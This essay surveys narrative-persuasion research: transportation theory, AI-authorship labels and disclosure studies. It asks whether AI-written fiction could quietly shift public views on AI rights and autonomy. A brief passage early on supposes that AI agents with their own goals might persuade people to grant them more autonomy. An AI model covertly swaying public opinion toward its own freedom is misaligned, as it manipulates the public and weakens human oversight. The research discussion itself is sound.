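# Narrative persuasion and the influence of AI-written stories on public attitudes toward AI

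## The claim about AI-written stories, and how it can be tested

Narrative persuasion is the change in people's beliefs or attitudes that comes from following a story, true or invented. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it for decades, almost entirely with stories by human authors. In the 2020s, language models also began to produce fiction, some of it about AI. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It can produce a paragraph or a whole novel by repeating that prediction.

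Suppose someone who opposes legal rights for AI systems reads an absorbing short story about an AI system that wants to leave the company that owns it. By the end, it is clear that the system deserves to leave. The reader does not know that an AI model wrote the story. That evening, the reader still opposes such rights, but with a little less conviction, and does not feel that they have heard an argument.

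Each part of this scene already exists. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a story that a new model had written when prompted for metafiction about AI and grief. Its narrator is a chatbot whose user has lost someone, according to The Hoya's *The Singularity Creative Writing Model Attempts Metafictional Literature*. The fall 2026 issue of the journal *Dædalus* printed "The Last Hours", whose narrator describes itself as "a pattern of code that learned to think about thinking". The editors disclosed that AI tools had generated the text, though D'Ammassa (2026), in *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, points out that people prompted, criticised and redirected it through several drafts. Much "AI-written" fiction is made this way, so the term here covers any story whose prose comes mainly from a model, however much a person steered it. Other editors find out late,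 if at all, that a model wrote what they published. The Martello Journal (2026), in *We Got Hosed*, apologised to its readers for publishing work that it is now "very confident" a model generated, though the contributor denies this.

A small shift in opinion would matter little in one reader but could matter a good deal across a population, because public opinion will help settle what legal standing AI systems get. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that a growing belief in conscious AI could lead to legal rights for AI systems even without scientific evidence of consciousness, and that some rights, such as a right to continued existence, might be dangerous to grant. AI autonomy, the freedom of AI systems to act without human direction or control, is a related but separate issue. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* expects that AI agents with goals of their own may try to persuade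 people to give them more autonomy, and The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become conscious* imagines machines that "plead their own case". AI-written fiction could shift opinion without any such motive, however, if a model had picked up a habit of phrasing or plot in training that favoured the same view often enough. The worry about this fiction also does not depend on whether AI systems deserve rights, since someone who thinks they do could still object to the public reaching that view through stories whose origin and influence it never noticed.

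### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the worry is a chain of seven claims.

1. Stories change what people believe about the real world.
2. They can do so without readers noticing an attempt to persuade them.
3. Stories about AI change attitudes to AI, including attitudes to its rights and its autonomy.
4. Machine-written stories do this about as well as human-written ones.
5. Readers cannot tell the two apart.
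6. Labels that disclose AI authorship do not remove the effect.
7. Enough of this fiction, leaning one way, reaches enough people to move public opinion.

These premises can fail separately, with different consequences for the claim. If premise 1 is false, the whole claim fails. If premise 2 is false, stories still persuade, but readers can see it happening and push back, as they do with an advertisement. Premise 4 would probably fail only by degree, and AI-written stories half as persuasive as human ones would still be worth worrying about if there were ten times as many of them.

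Premises 5 and 6 can partly substitute for each other, because a reader who recognises machine prose has in effect supplied the label. If knowing that a model wrote the story makes no difference to its influence, it doesn't matter whether readers can detect this. If knowing makes a large difference, the influence depends on whether readers detect the author or see a label. The argument fails on these two premises only if readers usually know and the knowledge protects them. "Cannot tell apart" also has to be read loosely, because people have some ability to tell. *A moral Turing test* (2026), a set of experiments in which people guessed whether a human or a model had written a short justification for a choice, found that guesses were correct more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter were wrong.

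Some evidence already supports the early premises, although much of it comes from material that is not fiction. In online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that false stories had a substantial lasting effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had almost none. This gives premise 1 some support but doesn't establish it for fiction, because a novel, unlike the information in those experiments, doesn't claim to be true. On premise 3, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes an earlier study, with more than 1,400 participants, in which short texts correcting misconceptions about robot and AI rights raised support for those rights. The most effective text gave examples of nonhumans that already have rights and duties. Opinion on the subject therefore seems easy to change, at least through open argument,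 but the study doesn't show whether a plot can have the same effect.

Premise 7 requires volume, readership and a slant, meaning a consistent lean in how a body of stories portrays its subject. Models do show a slant in other kinds of writing. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate salaries and found that replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10 per cent when every other detail of the job stayed the same. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models asked to improve people's posts shifted the opinions in them, even when told to preserve the meaning. Neither study covered fiction, where models could easily lean against AI because they can draw on a long tradition of stories about murderous computers.

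An example with invented numbers shows how much the argument depends on premise 7. Suppose one story shifts its readers' attitudes by a tenth of a standard deviation (a unit explained below), and one adult in twenty reads it. The average across all adults then shifts by a two-hundredth of a standard deviation, far too little for any opinion poll to detect. A visible change in public opinion would require many more readers, or many stories whose effects add up in the same person without fading. If half the stories lean the other way, the total effect may be close to zero.

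### Measuring a change of attitude

In psychology, an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, including how favorable or unfavorable it is and how strongly it is held. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with several statements, on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and averaging the answers. Using several statements reduces the effect of a quirk in the wording of any one of them.

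Experiences can be measured the same way. Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which Green and Appel (2024) define as an immersion in which all mental processes concentrate on the events of the narrative. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study in which some participants wrote stories with AI suggestions and others read a ready-made one, measured it with four items adapted from an established short scale. Participants rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) whether they could picture themselves in the scene, whether they were mentally involved, whether they wanted to learn how the story went on, and whether it affected them emotionally. The score is the average of the four ratings, so someone who answers 5, 6, 6 and 3 scores 5.0. It depends on how accurately people report their own experience, and it has no natural zero or unit.

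Experimenters randomly assign each participant one version of a text, so that the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, taste and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the text. Comparing people who read a lot of AI fiction with people who do not would show very little, because AI enthusiasts probably seek such stories out.

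A gap of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale is a bigger difference if everybody answers between 4 and 5 than if answers are scattered from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the gap between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their mean. The result is an effect size, often written *d*. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

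*Know Your Author* (2026) provides figures for a worked example of calculating an effect size. Its participants rated short fiction that carried a label naming a human author, a label naming an AI, or no label. The mean rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label, and the standard deviations were 1.28 and 1.54, or about 1.4 combined. The effect size is 0.20 divided by 1.4, or roughly 0.14. This means the average reader in the human-label group gave a higher rating than about 56 per cent of the AI-label group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups.

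That gap may have been due to chance. The study had roughly 250 participants, about 85 under each label, and two groups of that size will often differ by 0.15 standard deviations by chance alone. The statistical tests found no reliable effect, but this does not show that labels have no effect. An experimenter needs around 800 readers per group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14 standard deviations. If the argument about AI-written stories is right, the persuasive effects will be small, and small studies will miss most of them.

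Experiments will sometimes find effects that do not exist. If an experimenter measures four independent outcomes, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive is nearly 19 per cent. Dropping some participants or trying another scale after seeing the data can raise the risk further. The standard remedy is preregistration. As *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* explains, researchers fix the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a public repository before they see any outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. *Know Your Author* preregistered four primary outcomes, required stronger evidence for each because there were four, and reported that its hypotheses about the labels had failed. Without a registered plan, such a result can easily go unpublished.

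### Who wrote the story, and who readers think wrote it

The question "Do AI-written stories work as well as human ones?" combines two effects. The source effect is the difference that the actual author, a person or a model, makes through the words on the page. The label effect is the difference made by who the text is said to be by, whoever wrote it. In their introduction, the editors of *Dædalus* asked about the label effect: "Does the reader respond differently knowing the author is a machine?"

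An experimenter can separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of its label by varying them independently. Some participants read a text written by an AI and others read one written by a person. Within each group, half see a label naming an AI and half see a label naming a person, so half of all the labels are false. The invented figures below give the mean absorption in each of the four resulting groups on a 7-point scale.

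| | AI label | Human label | Label effect (AI minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 4.3 | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| Human text | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| Source effect (AI minus human) | +0.2 | +0.2 | |

Scores in the same column share a label, so the difference between them is the source effect. Under either label, the AI text absorbs readers slightly more, by 0.2 points. Comparing scores in the same row shows how the label affects a single text. The AI label lowers absorption by 0.4 points for both texts (from 4.7 to 4.3 for the AI text).

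A researcher who labeled every story truthfully would have only two groups, the AI text marked as AI (4.3) and the human text marked as human (4.5). The AI story would score 0.2 points lower despite being better written, because the better writing adds 0.2 points and the AI label takes away 0.4. This experiment would also leave out the group that matches the reader in the opening example, who thinks a person wrote the model's story. That group scores 4.7, the highest of the four.

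*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports something close to this reversal. People chose which of two passages, one by a model and one by a person, better matched a literary style. They picked the model's passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with correct labels, and 61.5 per cent when the model's passage was labelled as human. The labels alone account for the gap of 13.7 percentage points between the last two figures. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment with the full crossed design, which also found lower ratings under an AI label, whoever the author was.

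Real studies are less clean than the table in two ways. The effects in the invented figures simply add up, but in practice a label may hurt one text more than another. Also, most fiction people find online has no statement about AI, which is not the same as having a human label. In *Know Your Author*, the unlabelled stories got the lowest mean rating, 4.37, although the researchers had expected an intermediate one. The difference may well be noise, but it is a reason not to treat a missing label as a claim of human authorship.

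The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. Absorption is a step toward persuasion, and a reader's opinion of the prose is an even less direct measure of it. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research into how harshly people judge writing they believe a machine produced, but this doesn't show how the writing affected their beliefs. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases its finding on a test of 1,601 Americans, though it used ordinary persuasive messages rather than stories. A label could make people like a story less without reducing its influence.

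Most studies address only one or two of the seven premises. Appel, Malecki and colleagues tested whether AI-generated stories absorb and entertain readers as well as human ones do, which bears on premise 4 but doesn't cover labels or attitudes toward AI. Trabelsi and colleagues measured a slant in what models produce, but their study had no readers. An experiment on premises 3 to 6 together would need stories about AI by both human and AI authors, presented with true labels, false labels or no label. Researchers would also need to ask readers who they thought had written the text, and measure their views on AI rights and autonomy, then measure those views again some weeks later. This still wouldn't test premise 7, because a laboratory experiment can't measure how many such stories are in circulation or who reads them.

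## How absorption in a story changes what readers believe

Decades of experiments support the idea that stories change what people believe about the real world. Much of this research starts from narrative transportation, which the cognitive psychologist Richard Gerrig described in 1993 by comparing a reader to a traveller. The traveller goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of the home world, and returns "somewhat changed by the journey".

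Green and Brock (2000) turned this comparison into a testable theory in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. In their account, transportation combines attention, mental imagery and feeling. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room and, more importantly, may not think of facts that contradict the story. Readers can also feel strong emotions about events they know are invented, and may finish the story with some of their beliefs changed. Later research has qualified the idea that readers leave the real world behind. Green and Appel describe experiments in which attention rose and fell with a film's suspense, and in which more transported people also thought more about themselves and the real world.

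Transportation is more than attention, because a person can attend closely to a story without entering its world. In a 2010 experiment by Sestir and Green, some viewers of a film clip imagined being inside the movie while others concentrated on its colour scheme. The second group reported less transportation, but no less identification with the characters. Identification means temporarily losing awareness of oneself and taking on a character's feelings, goals and point of view. It often accompanies transportation, but in a small meta-analysis of health stories, first-person narration increased identification without reliably increasing transportation. Enjoyment is also distinct from transportation. Readers in a 2013 study by Kidd and Castano enjoyed prize-winning literary stories less than popular fiction, but were not reliably more or less transported by them.

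The four-item measure of absorption described earlier comes from a longer questionnaire by Green and Brock. The full version has 15 statements rated on the same scale from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 15 to 105. The additional statements cover, for example, whether readers' minds wandered (which lowers the score) and how vividly they pictured particular characters or places. To check whether scores depend on the story, the researchers gave 38 students either a story about a child's murder or a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives the child a fit of giggles. Scores averaged 73.9 for the murder story and 62.3 for the other version. One weakness is that a few items, such as "The events in the narrative have changed my life," come close to measuring persuasion itself.

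### The "Murder at the Mall" experiments

"Murder at the Mall" is a nine-page true account adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. The story contains no argument, but its events suggest that malls are dangerous, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. Green and Brock tested whether readers came to hold such story-consistent beliefs, which are beliefs about the real world that match what a story implies.

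In the first experiment, 97 students read the story and then answered questions about those topics, such as how often stabbing deaths occur in the United States and at Ohio malls, and whether psychiatric patients should be free to leave their institutions unsupervised. Green and Brock compared the more transported half of the readers with the less transported half. The more transported readers scored 11.35 on the violence questions and the others 10.26, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. They also rated Katie more warmly and favoured tighter restrictions on patients, though the difference on restrictions narrowly missed statistical significance. A second experiment with 69 students and a third with 274 gave similar but uneven results. When Green and Brock combined the three, all the belief measures showed a reliable difference in the expected direction.

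These comparisons cannot show that transportation caused the beliefs, because nobody controlled how absorbed the readers were. The researchers tried to control absorption with instructions. In the second experiment, they asked some students to read as if preparing to play the older sister, some just to pay attention, and others to look for words too hard for a nine- or ten-year-old. The acting instructions did not reliably increase transportation. The word search lowered it only slightly, and several students said they forgot the task because the story drew them in.

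A fourth experiment used a milder story, "Two Were Left", about a starving boy and his dog stranded on the ice. The boy makes a knife but cannot bring himself to kill the dog, and a pilot rescues them both. This time the word search lowered transportation, from 63.8 to 59.0. Students then rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship on a 7-point scale. Those who read the story normally averaged 4.86, those who did the word search averaged 4.65, and 135 students who had read an unrelated story or none at all averaged 4.50. Reading the story normally moved beliefs by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the word search removed roughly half of that effect.

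The difference in beliefs between ordinary readers and word searchers is the paper's best evidence that transportation itself matters, but it is not very strong, because word searchers also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, the difference was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant when they adjusted for how many story elements readers mentioned in their own words.

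All four experiments also varied what readers were told about the story's truth. Some saw it presented as a newspaper report or historical account, others as a short story from a fiction magazine, and in the third experiment a further group read that it was a physician's dream. None of these labels affected transportation, and they had no consistent effect on beliefs. Readers in the first three experiments may have ignored the label, since about a third could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was true. In the fourth, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began reading. Nearly all of them remembered the answer, but the label still made no difference. Knowing that a story is invented does not seem to protect readers from its influence, though the same may not be true of knowing who, or what, wrote it.

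### From absorption to belief

In transportation theory, absorption changes beliefs by triggering or suppressing other mental processes. The best known of these is counterarguing, which means mentally objecting to a message while taking it in. Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people accept a statement as they understand it and need extra effort to reject it. An absorbed reader would have to break off from the story to make that effort, and has little reason to do so if the story has no explicit thesis.

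After reading "Murder at the Mall", students listed thoughts such as "Horrifying" and hardly any for or against the views the story implied, which fits this account. In the second experiment, Green and Brock also asked readers to reread the text and circle "false notes", anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. On average, the more transported half circled about 4 and the less transported half between 10 and 11. People who generally enjoy hard thinking circled no more than others. But readers did this after answering the belief questions, and they could find a detail unconvincing without disputing a view about psychiatric patients. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun, summarised by Green and Appel, provides more direct evidence. It found that stories provoked less resistance than non-narrative messages, including less counterarguing and anger, even when they were obviously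 meant to persuade.

Mental imagery may persuade readers by making a story resemble direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. In one experiment, people who had practised imagining sights, sounds and smells were more transported into a story and behaved more helpfully afterwards than people who read it as they would for leisure. Few other persuasion studies have tested imagery directly.

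Emotion can push beliefs in a particular direction, as when a story about an illness makes readers afraid of it and more willing to take precautions. Nabi and Green proposed in 2015 that shifts between emotions, such as fear and relief, hold a reader's attention and so deepen transportation. Two later studies that tracked people's emotions through a story supported this idea.

A reader who grows fond of a character may give more weight to what the character believes or goes through, much as a listener gives more weight to a speaker they trust. Huang and Green found that a story in which an initially sceptical woman came to support the COVID-19 vaccine persuaded African-American participants better than one in which she favoured it from the start. The effect can even reverse depending on which character readers identify with. In an Israeli experiment, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues used a story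 about two characters who disagreed over campus demonstrations. Readers who identified with the character on the other side moderated their views, while those who identified with the character on their own side became more extreme. It is still unclear how much of transportation's effect depends on characters. Green and Brock found that liking for the sisters in their story could account for the effect on only one of their belief measures, agreement that crime doesn't pay.

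### Two models of resistance

Researchers have built these processes into two main models of how stories overcome resistance. Slater and Rouner's extended elaboration likelihood model (2002) adapts an older theory in which lasting persuasion requires the motivation and ability to think through a message's arguments. In the adapted model, interest in the plot and identification with the characters replace interest in the topic. An appealing storyline, good production, characters who resemble the audience and an unobtrusive message increase absorption, which makes readers less likely to argue against the message and moves their beliefs toward the story's.

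In her entertainment overcoming resistance model (2008), Moyer-Gusé links several kinds of resistance to persuasion with the parts of the story experience that can reduce them. Involvement in the plot can hide the attempt to persuade and so prevent reactance, the urge to defy pressure from others. Feeling friendship with a character builds trust. Identifying with a character who falls ill can weaken a viewer's belief that they could never get the illness themselves. Enjoyment also brings people to messages they would otherwise avoid.

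The two models differ most clearly on what happens when the audience can see that a story is meant to persuade them. In Slater and Rouner's model, an obvious message should disturb absorption, bring back counterarguing and have little effect. In Moyer-Gusé's, reactance might return, but the story could still make viewers feel vulnerable or attract people who would never read a leaflet. The evidence, including Ratcliff and Sun's result on obvious persuasion, fits her model somewhat better. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) found that dramas made to change attitudes or behaviour worked about as well as those made to entertain. That comparison is rough, because researchers tested the two kinds of drama on different topics and in different settings. A proper test would measure each form of resistance separately. If beliefs changed while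 counterarguing stayed the same, that would count against Slater and Rouner's model but not against Moyer-Gusé's.

### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) counts 17 meta-analyses on narrative persuasion published between 1997 and 2023. Their results can look contradictory because they don't all compare stories with the same thing.

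Rahmani and colleagues mainly compared people who had seen or heard a story with people who had received no message or an unrelated one. The 77 experiments they collected, with 24,380 participants, all used film, television or audio. Braddock and Dillard's earlier meta-analysis (2016) made a similar comparison. In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) instead compared the persuasiveness of stories with that of non-narrative messages, such as brochures, using 14 studies that measured the effect both immediately and later. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with Braddock and Dillard's correlations converted to the same unit.

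| Meta-analysis | Story compared with | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Braddock and Dillard | No message or a similar control | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Non-narrative message | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | – |
| Oschatz and Marker, after a delay | Non-narrative message | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

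Stories have a small to medium effect compared with no message. Their advantage over other messages is only about half as large for attitudes and intentions, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero for beliefs.

In *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (2014), van Laer and colleagues studied transportation, or absorption in a story, by pooling 132 effect sizes from 76 articles. They found that people who were more transported showed more story-consistent beliefs, attitudes and intentions. This finding links two responses to a story, so it does not show how much the story influenced its average reader.

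We can be less sure that these averages apply to written fiction. Shen, Sheer and Li pooled 25 health studies in 2015 and found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for print. However, Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media. In Oschatz and Marker's immediate results, the advantage of stories over non-narrative messages was larger in print (0.23) than in audio or video (0.08), though the difference could be due to chance. Together, these results give no good reason to think that print is weaker.

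The setting matters more. In Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, stories had an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories and 0.11 in field experiments, which are closer to everyday conditions. The uncertainty range for the field estimate includes zero. A story half-read on a phone probably has an effect closer to the field figure.

An effect of 0.28 standard deviations is hard to notice in a single reader. If answers on a 7-point attitude scale have a standard deviation of 1.4, the effect is about 0.4 points, less than the difference between "slightly disagree" and "neutral". The average reader would agree with the story's view more than about 61 per cent of people who had not read it. The same average change could result from every reader moving by 0.4 points, or from one in five moving by two points and the rest not at all.

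The same shift can matter across many readers. Suppose 40 per cent of a group support a policy and their underlying attitudes follow a bell curve. A shift of 0.28 standard deviations would raise support to about 51 per cent, while the field estimate of 0.11 would raise it to about 44 per cent. These figures apply only to people who read the story, and only if the change lasts.

### Whether the effects last

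General theories of persuasion predict that the influence of fiction will fade quickly, because readers do not think hard about its claims. Transportation theory allows for that influence to grow. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested these two possibilities on 81 people, who read either a control story or a fictional story containing true and false statements about the real world. Earlier experiments of this kind had used claims such as "mental illness is contagious." Some participants reported their beliefs straight after reading and others two weeks later.

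The false statements had a large effect on readers' beliefs immediately and a larger one after two weeks, an increase psychologists call an absolute sleeper effect. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty was back to normal two weeks later. The usual explanation for the sleeper effect is that readers at first discount a claim because it came from a story. If they forget the source sooner than the claim, they lose that reason to doubt it.

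The experiment had only about 20 people for each combination of story and delay, and the growth was measured by comparing different people. It also tested beliefs about facts mentioned in passing, which may not change in the same way as attitudes implied by a plot. Green and Appel report that in later experiments by Fazio and colleagues, transportation was unrelated to whether readers picked up false facts, and false facts in lists misled people more than false facts in stories.

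Larger collections of studies suggest that effects last but do not usually grow. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 immediately and 0.20 after delays of a week to two years, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the effect declined in almost every study that measured the same outcome both early and late. Oschatz and Marker found that stories kept their advantage over other messages for up to six months, though the effects of both may have faded at a similar rate. They estimated that the advantage shrank by 0.002 standard deviations a day, which they treat as close to zero, but over two months that would add up to 0.12, most of the advantage they found.

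### Objections to the evidence

Most studies measure transportation without controlling it, so agreement with a story may cause absorption rather than result from it. Someone who already thinks that psychiatric patients are dangerous might find "Murder at the Mall" more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict how transported the students became, but transportation predicted changes in their beliefs about psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just. Transportation does vary with readers' backgrounds, however. In Green's 2004 study, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Students with more personal knowledge of the story's themes were more transported, as were those who found the story more realistic.

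Experiments that manipulate absorption would show whether it changes beliefs, but most have only managed to reduce it, for example by giving readers a distracting task, which can interfere with more than absorption. Oschatz and Marker estimated that absorption, which researchers call transportation, accounted for 0.01 standard deviations of a story's immediate advantage over other messages, though they had few studies to work with. Absorption may therefore explain less of narrative persuasion than the theory suggests, and a highly absorbing text is not necessarily highly persuasive. The evidence that stories change beliefs does not depend on absorption, because it comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a story or a control group.

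Journals might also publish experiments that find an effect and reject those that don't, which would inflate every average in the table. If so, small studies should report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Rahmani and colleagues, who also searched for unpublished dissertations, found almost no such relationship across 377 results. Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of bias in the delayed effects either, although a test with only 14 studies could easily miss it. Publication bias is therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. The gap between laboratory and field results is a better reason to suspect that the averages overstate the effect in everyday life.

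A typical experiment also uses one short text, so its result may be specific to that text. The meta-analyses reduce this problem by pooling results from dozens of different stories, including full-length films and radio serials. Longer exposure may also have a larger effect. In a review of research on prejudice, which Green and Appel discuss, Paluck and colleagues warn that brief, cheap interventions tend to have small and passing effects. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that longer messages influenced behaviour more than shorter ones. The main evidence on the effect of many stories over years comes from research on cultivation, the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes people's picture of the real world. Much of this research compares heavy and light viewers, who may have differed before they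 watched anything.

Finally, stories may persuade no better than plain arguments, in which case they may be no special cause for worry. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experiments that compared film or audio stories with non-narrative messages carrying the same information. The stories did better by 0.23 on average, but the uncertainty was so large that the true difference could be zero. In Oschatz and Marker's analysis, fiction's advantage was under 0.1 both immediately and later, and was not statistically significant. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories changed intentions more.

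The premise survives this objection because it requires only that stories change beliefs, not that they do so better than arguments. Krause and Rucker found that a story makes people process arguments less thoroughly, which helps a weak case and can hurt a strong one. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories could be who they reach, because people seek out entertainment and avoid messages they expect to disagree with. Their experiments could not test this, since none that compared a story with a plain message let participants choose whether to watch.

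## What makes persuasion covert

One worry about AI-written fiction is that readers will not notice its influence. Persuasion is covert when the people it influences do not know its source, its aim, or that it is persuasion at all. One of these can be hidden while the others are obvious. When Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers as "Publius" in the 1780s, readers could not be sure who wrote the essays, but they could see that the writers wanted the US Constitution ratified. A doctor who recommends a drug without mentioning that its maker pays him hides only an aim.

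Persuasion is especially easy to hide in a story. *Stories in Action* gives the example of one character who is about to make a bad choice about their health and another who pleads with them to consider the consequences. The audience hears the whole argument, but it is addressed to another character. Even if a health ministry put its name and purpose in the opening credits, many viewers would still feel during that scene that they were just following the plot.

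A label such as "written by an AI" discloses only part of a story's source. Readers still don't learn who wrote the prompt, which organisation paid for the story, what either of them wanted, or that the story might change their minds. A label naming the company that paid is more informative, because most people can guess what a company wants. So if an experiment finds that an AI label doesn't reduce a text's influence, other kinds of disclosure might still do so.

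### How people defend themselves

The best-known account of how people deal with persuasion comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn what persuaders want, what tactics they use and how to cope with them. To use this persuasion knowledge as a defence, someone has to recognise that a message is an attempt to persuade, then judge the persuader's aim and whether the tactic is fair, and then decide how to respond. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reports that the model has grown in importance and inspired work well beyond marketing.

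Suppose someone reads a blog post praising a blender and then notices that the manufacturer paid for the post. The post, which had looked like a friend's advice, now looks like a sales pitch. Friestad and Wright called this a change in meaning, and Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, add that it may leave people feeling deceived. The reader might cope with the persuasion by discounting the praise or no longer trusting the blog, but coping does not require resistance, and the reader might also decide that the blender still sounds good.

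*How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* points out that people are unlikely to reflect on advertising they have not recognised as advertising, and drama makes recognition much less likely. For *Explaining the Effects of Narrative in an Entertainment Television Program* (2010), Moyer-Gusé and Nabi showed 367 American students either an episode of the teen drama *The OC* about an unplanned pregnancy or a news-style programme with the same message. The students rated the programme's aim on a scale from 1 (to entertain) to 7 (to persuade). The drama averaged 2.75 and the news-style programme 6.29, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. The students may have been right that *The OC* aimed mainly to entertain, since it was a commercial series.

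Among students who watched the drama, those who saw more persuasive intent also reported more reactance, and those who felt more reactance were less inclined to use contraception. But seeing persuasive intent had practically no correlation with planning to use contraception, so there was little sign that noticing it protected viewers from the message. The drama itself had mixed effects. Women's intentions to use contraception rose slightly, from 6.09 to 6.23 on a 7-point scale, while men's fell.

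### Telling people about the aim

Most experiments on disclosure use product placement or native advertising, which is paid content that imitates the articles or posts around it. Amazeen and Wojdynski (2017) report that in experiments, often fewer than 20 per cent of people who read a sponsored article recognised it as advertising. Many who notice the word "sponsored" do not realise that it means somebody paid for the article.

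Disclosures are easy to miss. Boerman and van Reijmersdal (2016) reviewed 21 studies in *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* and found that the share of people who noticed or remembered a disclosure varied widely. In one study, 29 per cent of people remembered the label on a magazine advertorial. For disclosures in television programmes and films, the figure ranged from 16 to 76 per cent. For video news releases, which are publicity clips that broadcasters show as news, it was 19 per cent in one study and 47 per cent in another. In an eye-tracking experiment with a police series, the share of viewers who looked at the disclosure ranged from 8 to 94 per cent, depending on which of three types they saw.

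Some of this variation comes from how the disclosure is designed. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers recognised native advertising more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom and used the word "advertising" or "sponsored". Most publishers put it at the top, according to Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*. Television viewers also remembered a disclosure at the start of a programme less well than a later one. Boerman and van Reijmersdal report that people who were more involved in a programme were less likely to remember the disclosure, probably because they had less attention to spare. This is a particular concern for fiction, because readers absorbed in a story may also forget a note on its first page.

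Even a disclosure that is hard to miss may do little to help people recognise advertising. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents' advertising literacy*, a study of 3,149 adolescents, 80 per cent recognised adverts with full disclosure, 69 per cent with partial disclosure and 65 per cent with none. *This is Advertising!* found that disclosing product placement on television made no reliable difference to whether adolescents recognised it as advertising.

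Eisend and colleagues combined 61 papers and found that, on average, disclosure made people more resistant, lowered their opinion of the brand and made the message or its source seem less credible. They also separated persuasion knowledge into recognising that content is sponsored and understanding that it is meant to persuade. Recognition helped people remember the brand, but only understanding the intent changed what they thought of it. If fiction works the same way, an AI label would be a weak form of disclosure, because readers would learn what kind of text they were reading but not of any intent behind it.

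Understanding that a message is meant to persuade does not necessarily make people resist it either. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* reports that 30 of the 58 children who saw a disclosure could not recall it. The 28 who could recall it understood the persuasive intent much better than 50 children who had seen no disclosure (4.46 against 3.31), but they liked the brand about as much (4.46 against 4.45). These groups are small, and the children who remembered the disclosure may already have been unusually alert to advertising.

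A longer and blunter warning might do more. Appel (2022), in *Affective resistance to narrative persuasion*, tested one on 218 people before they watched one of two three-minute commercials with full plots. In one, an unemployed father hides the family's troubles from his daughter, and in the other, a schoolboy woos a girl with hamburgers. Half the viewers first read an interview with a supposed PR manager, who said he meant to manipulate them by stirring up emotions that would transfer to the brand. The others read an interview with a supposed director, who said he wanted to immerse and move his audience.

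The warning lowered absorption by 0.36 standard deviations and made the story seem cornier and less authentic, by 0.34. It did not increase counterarguing, so viewers who knew about the manipulation seem to have resisted by finding the film phoney rather than by disputing it. They also liked the commercial a little less, but their interest in buying did not change. Their attitude to the brand fell by 0.23, which was not statistically significant. This result is inconclusive because groups of about 110 are too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

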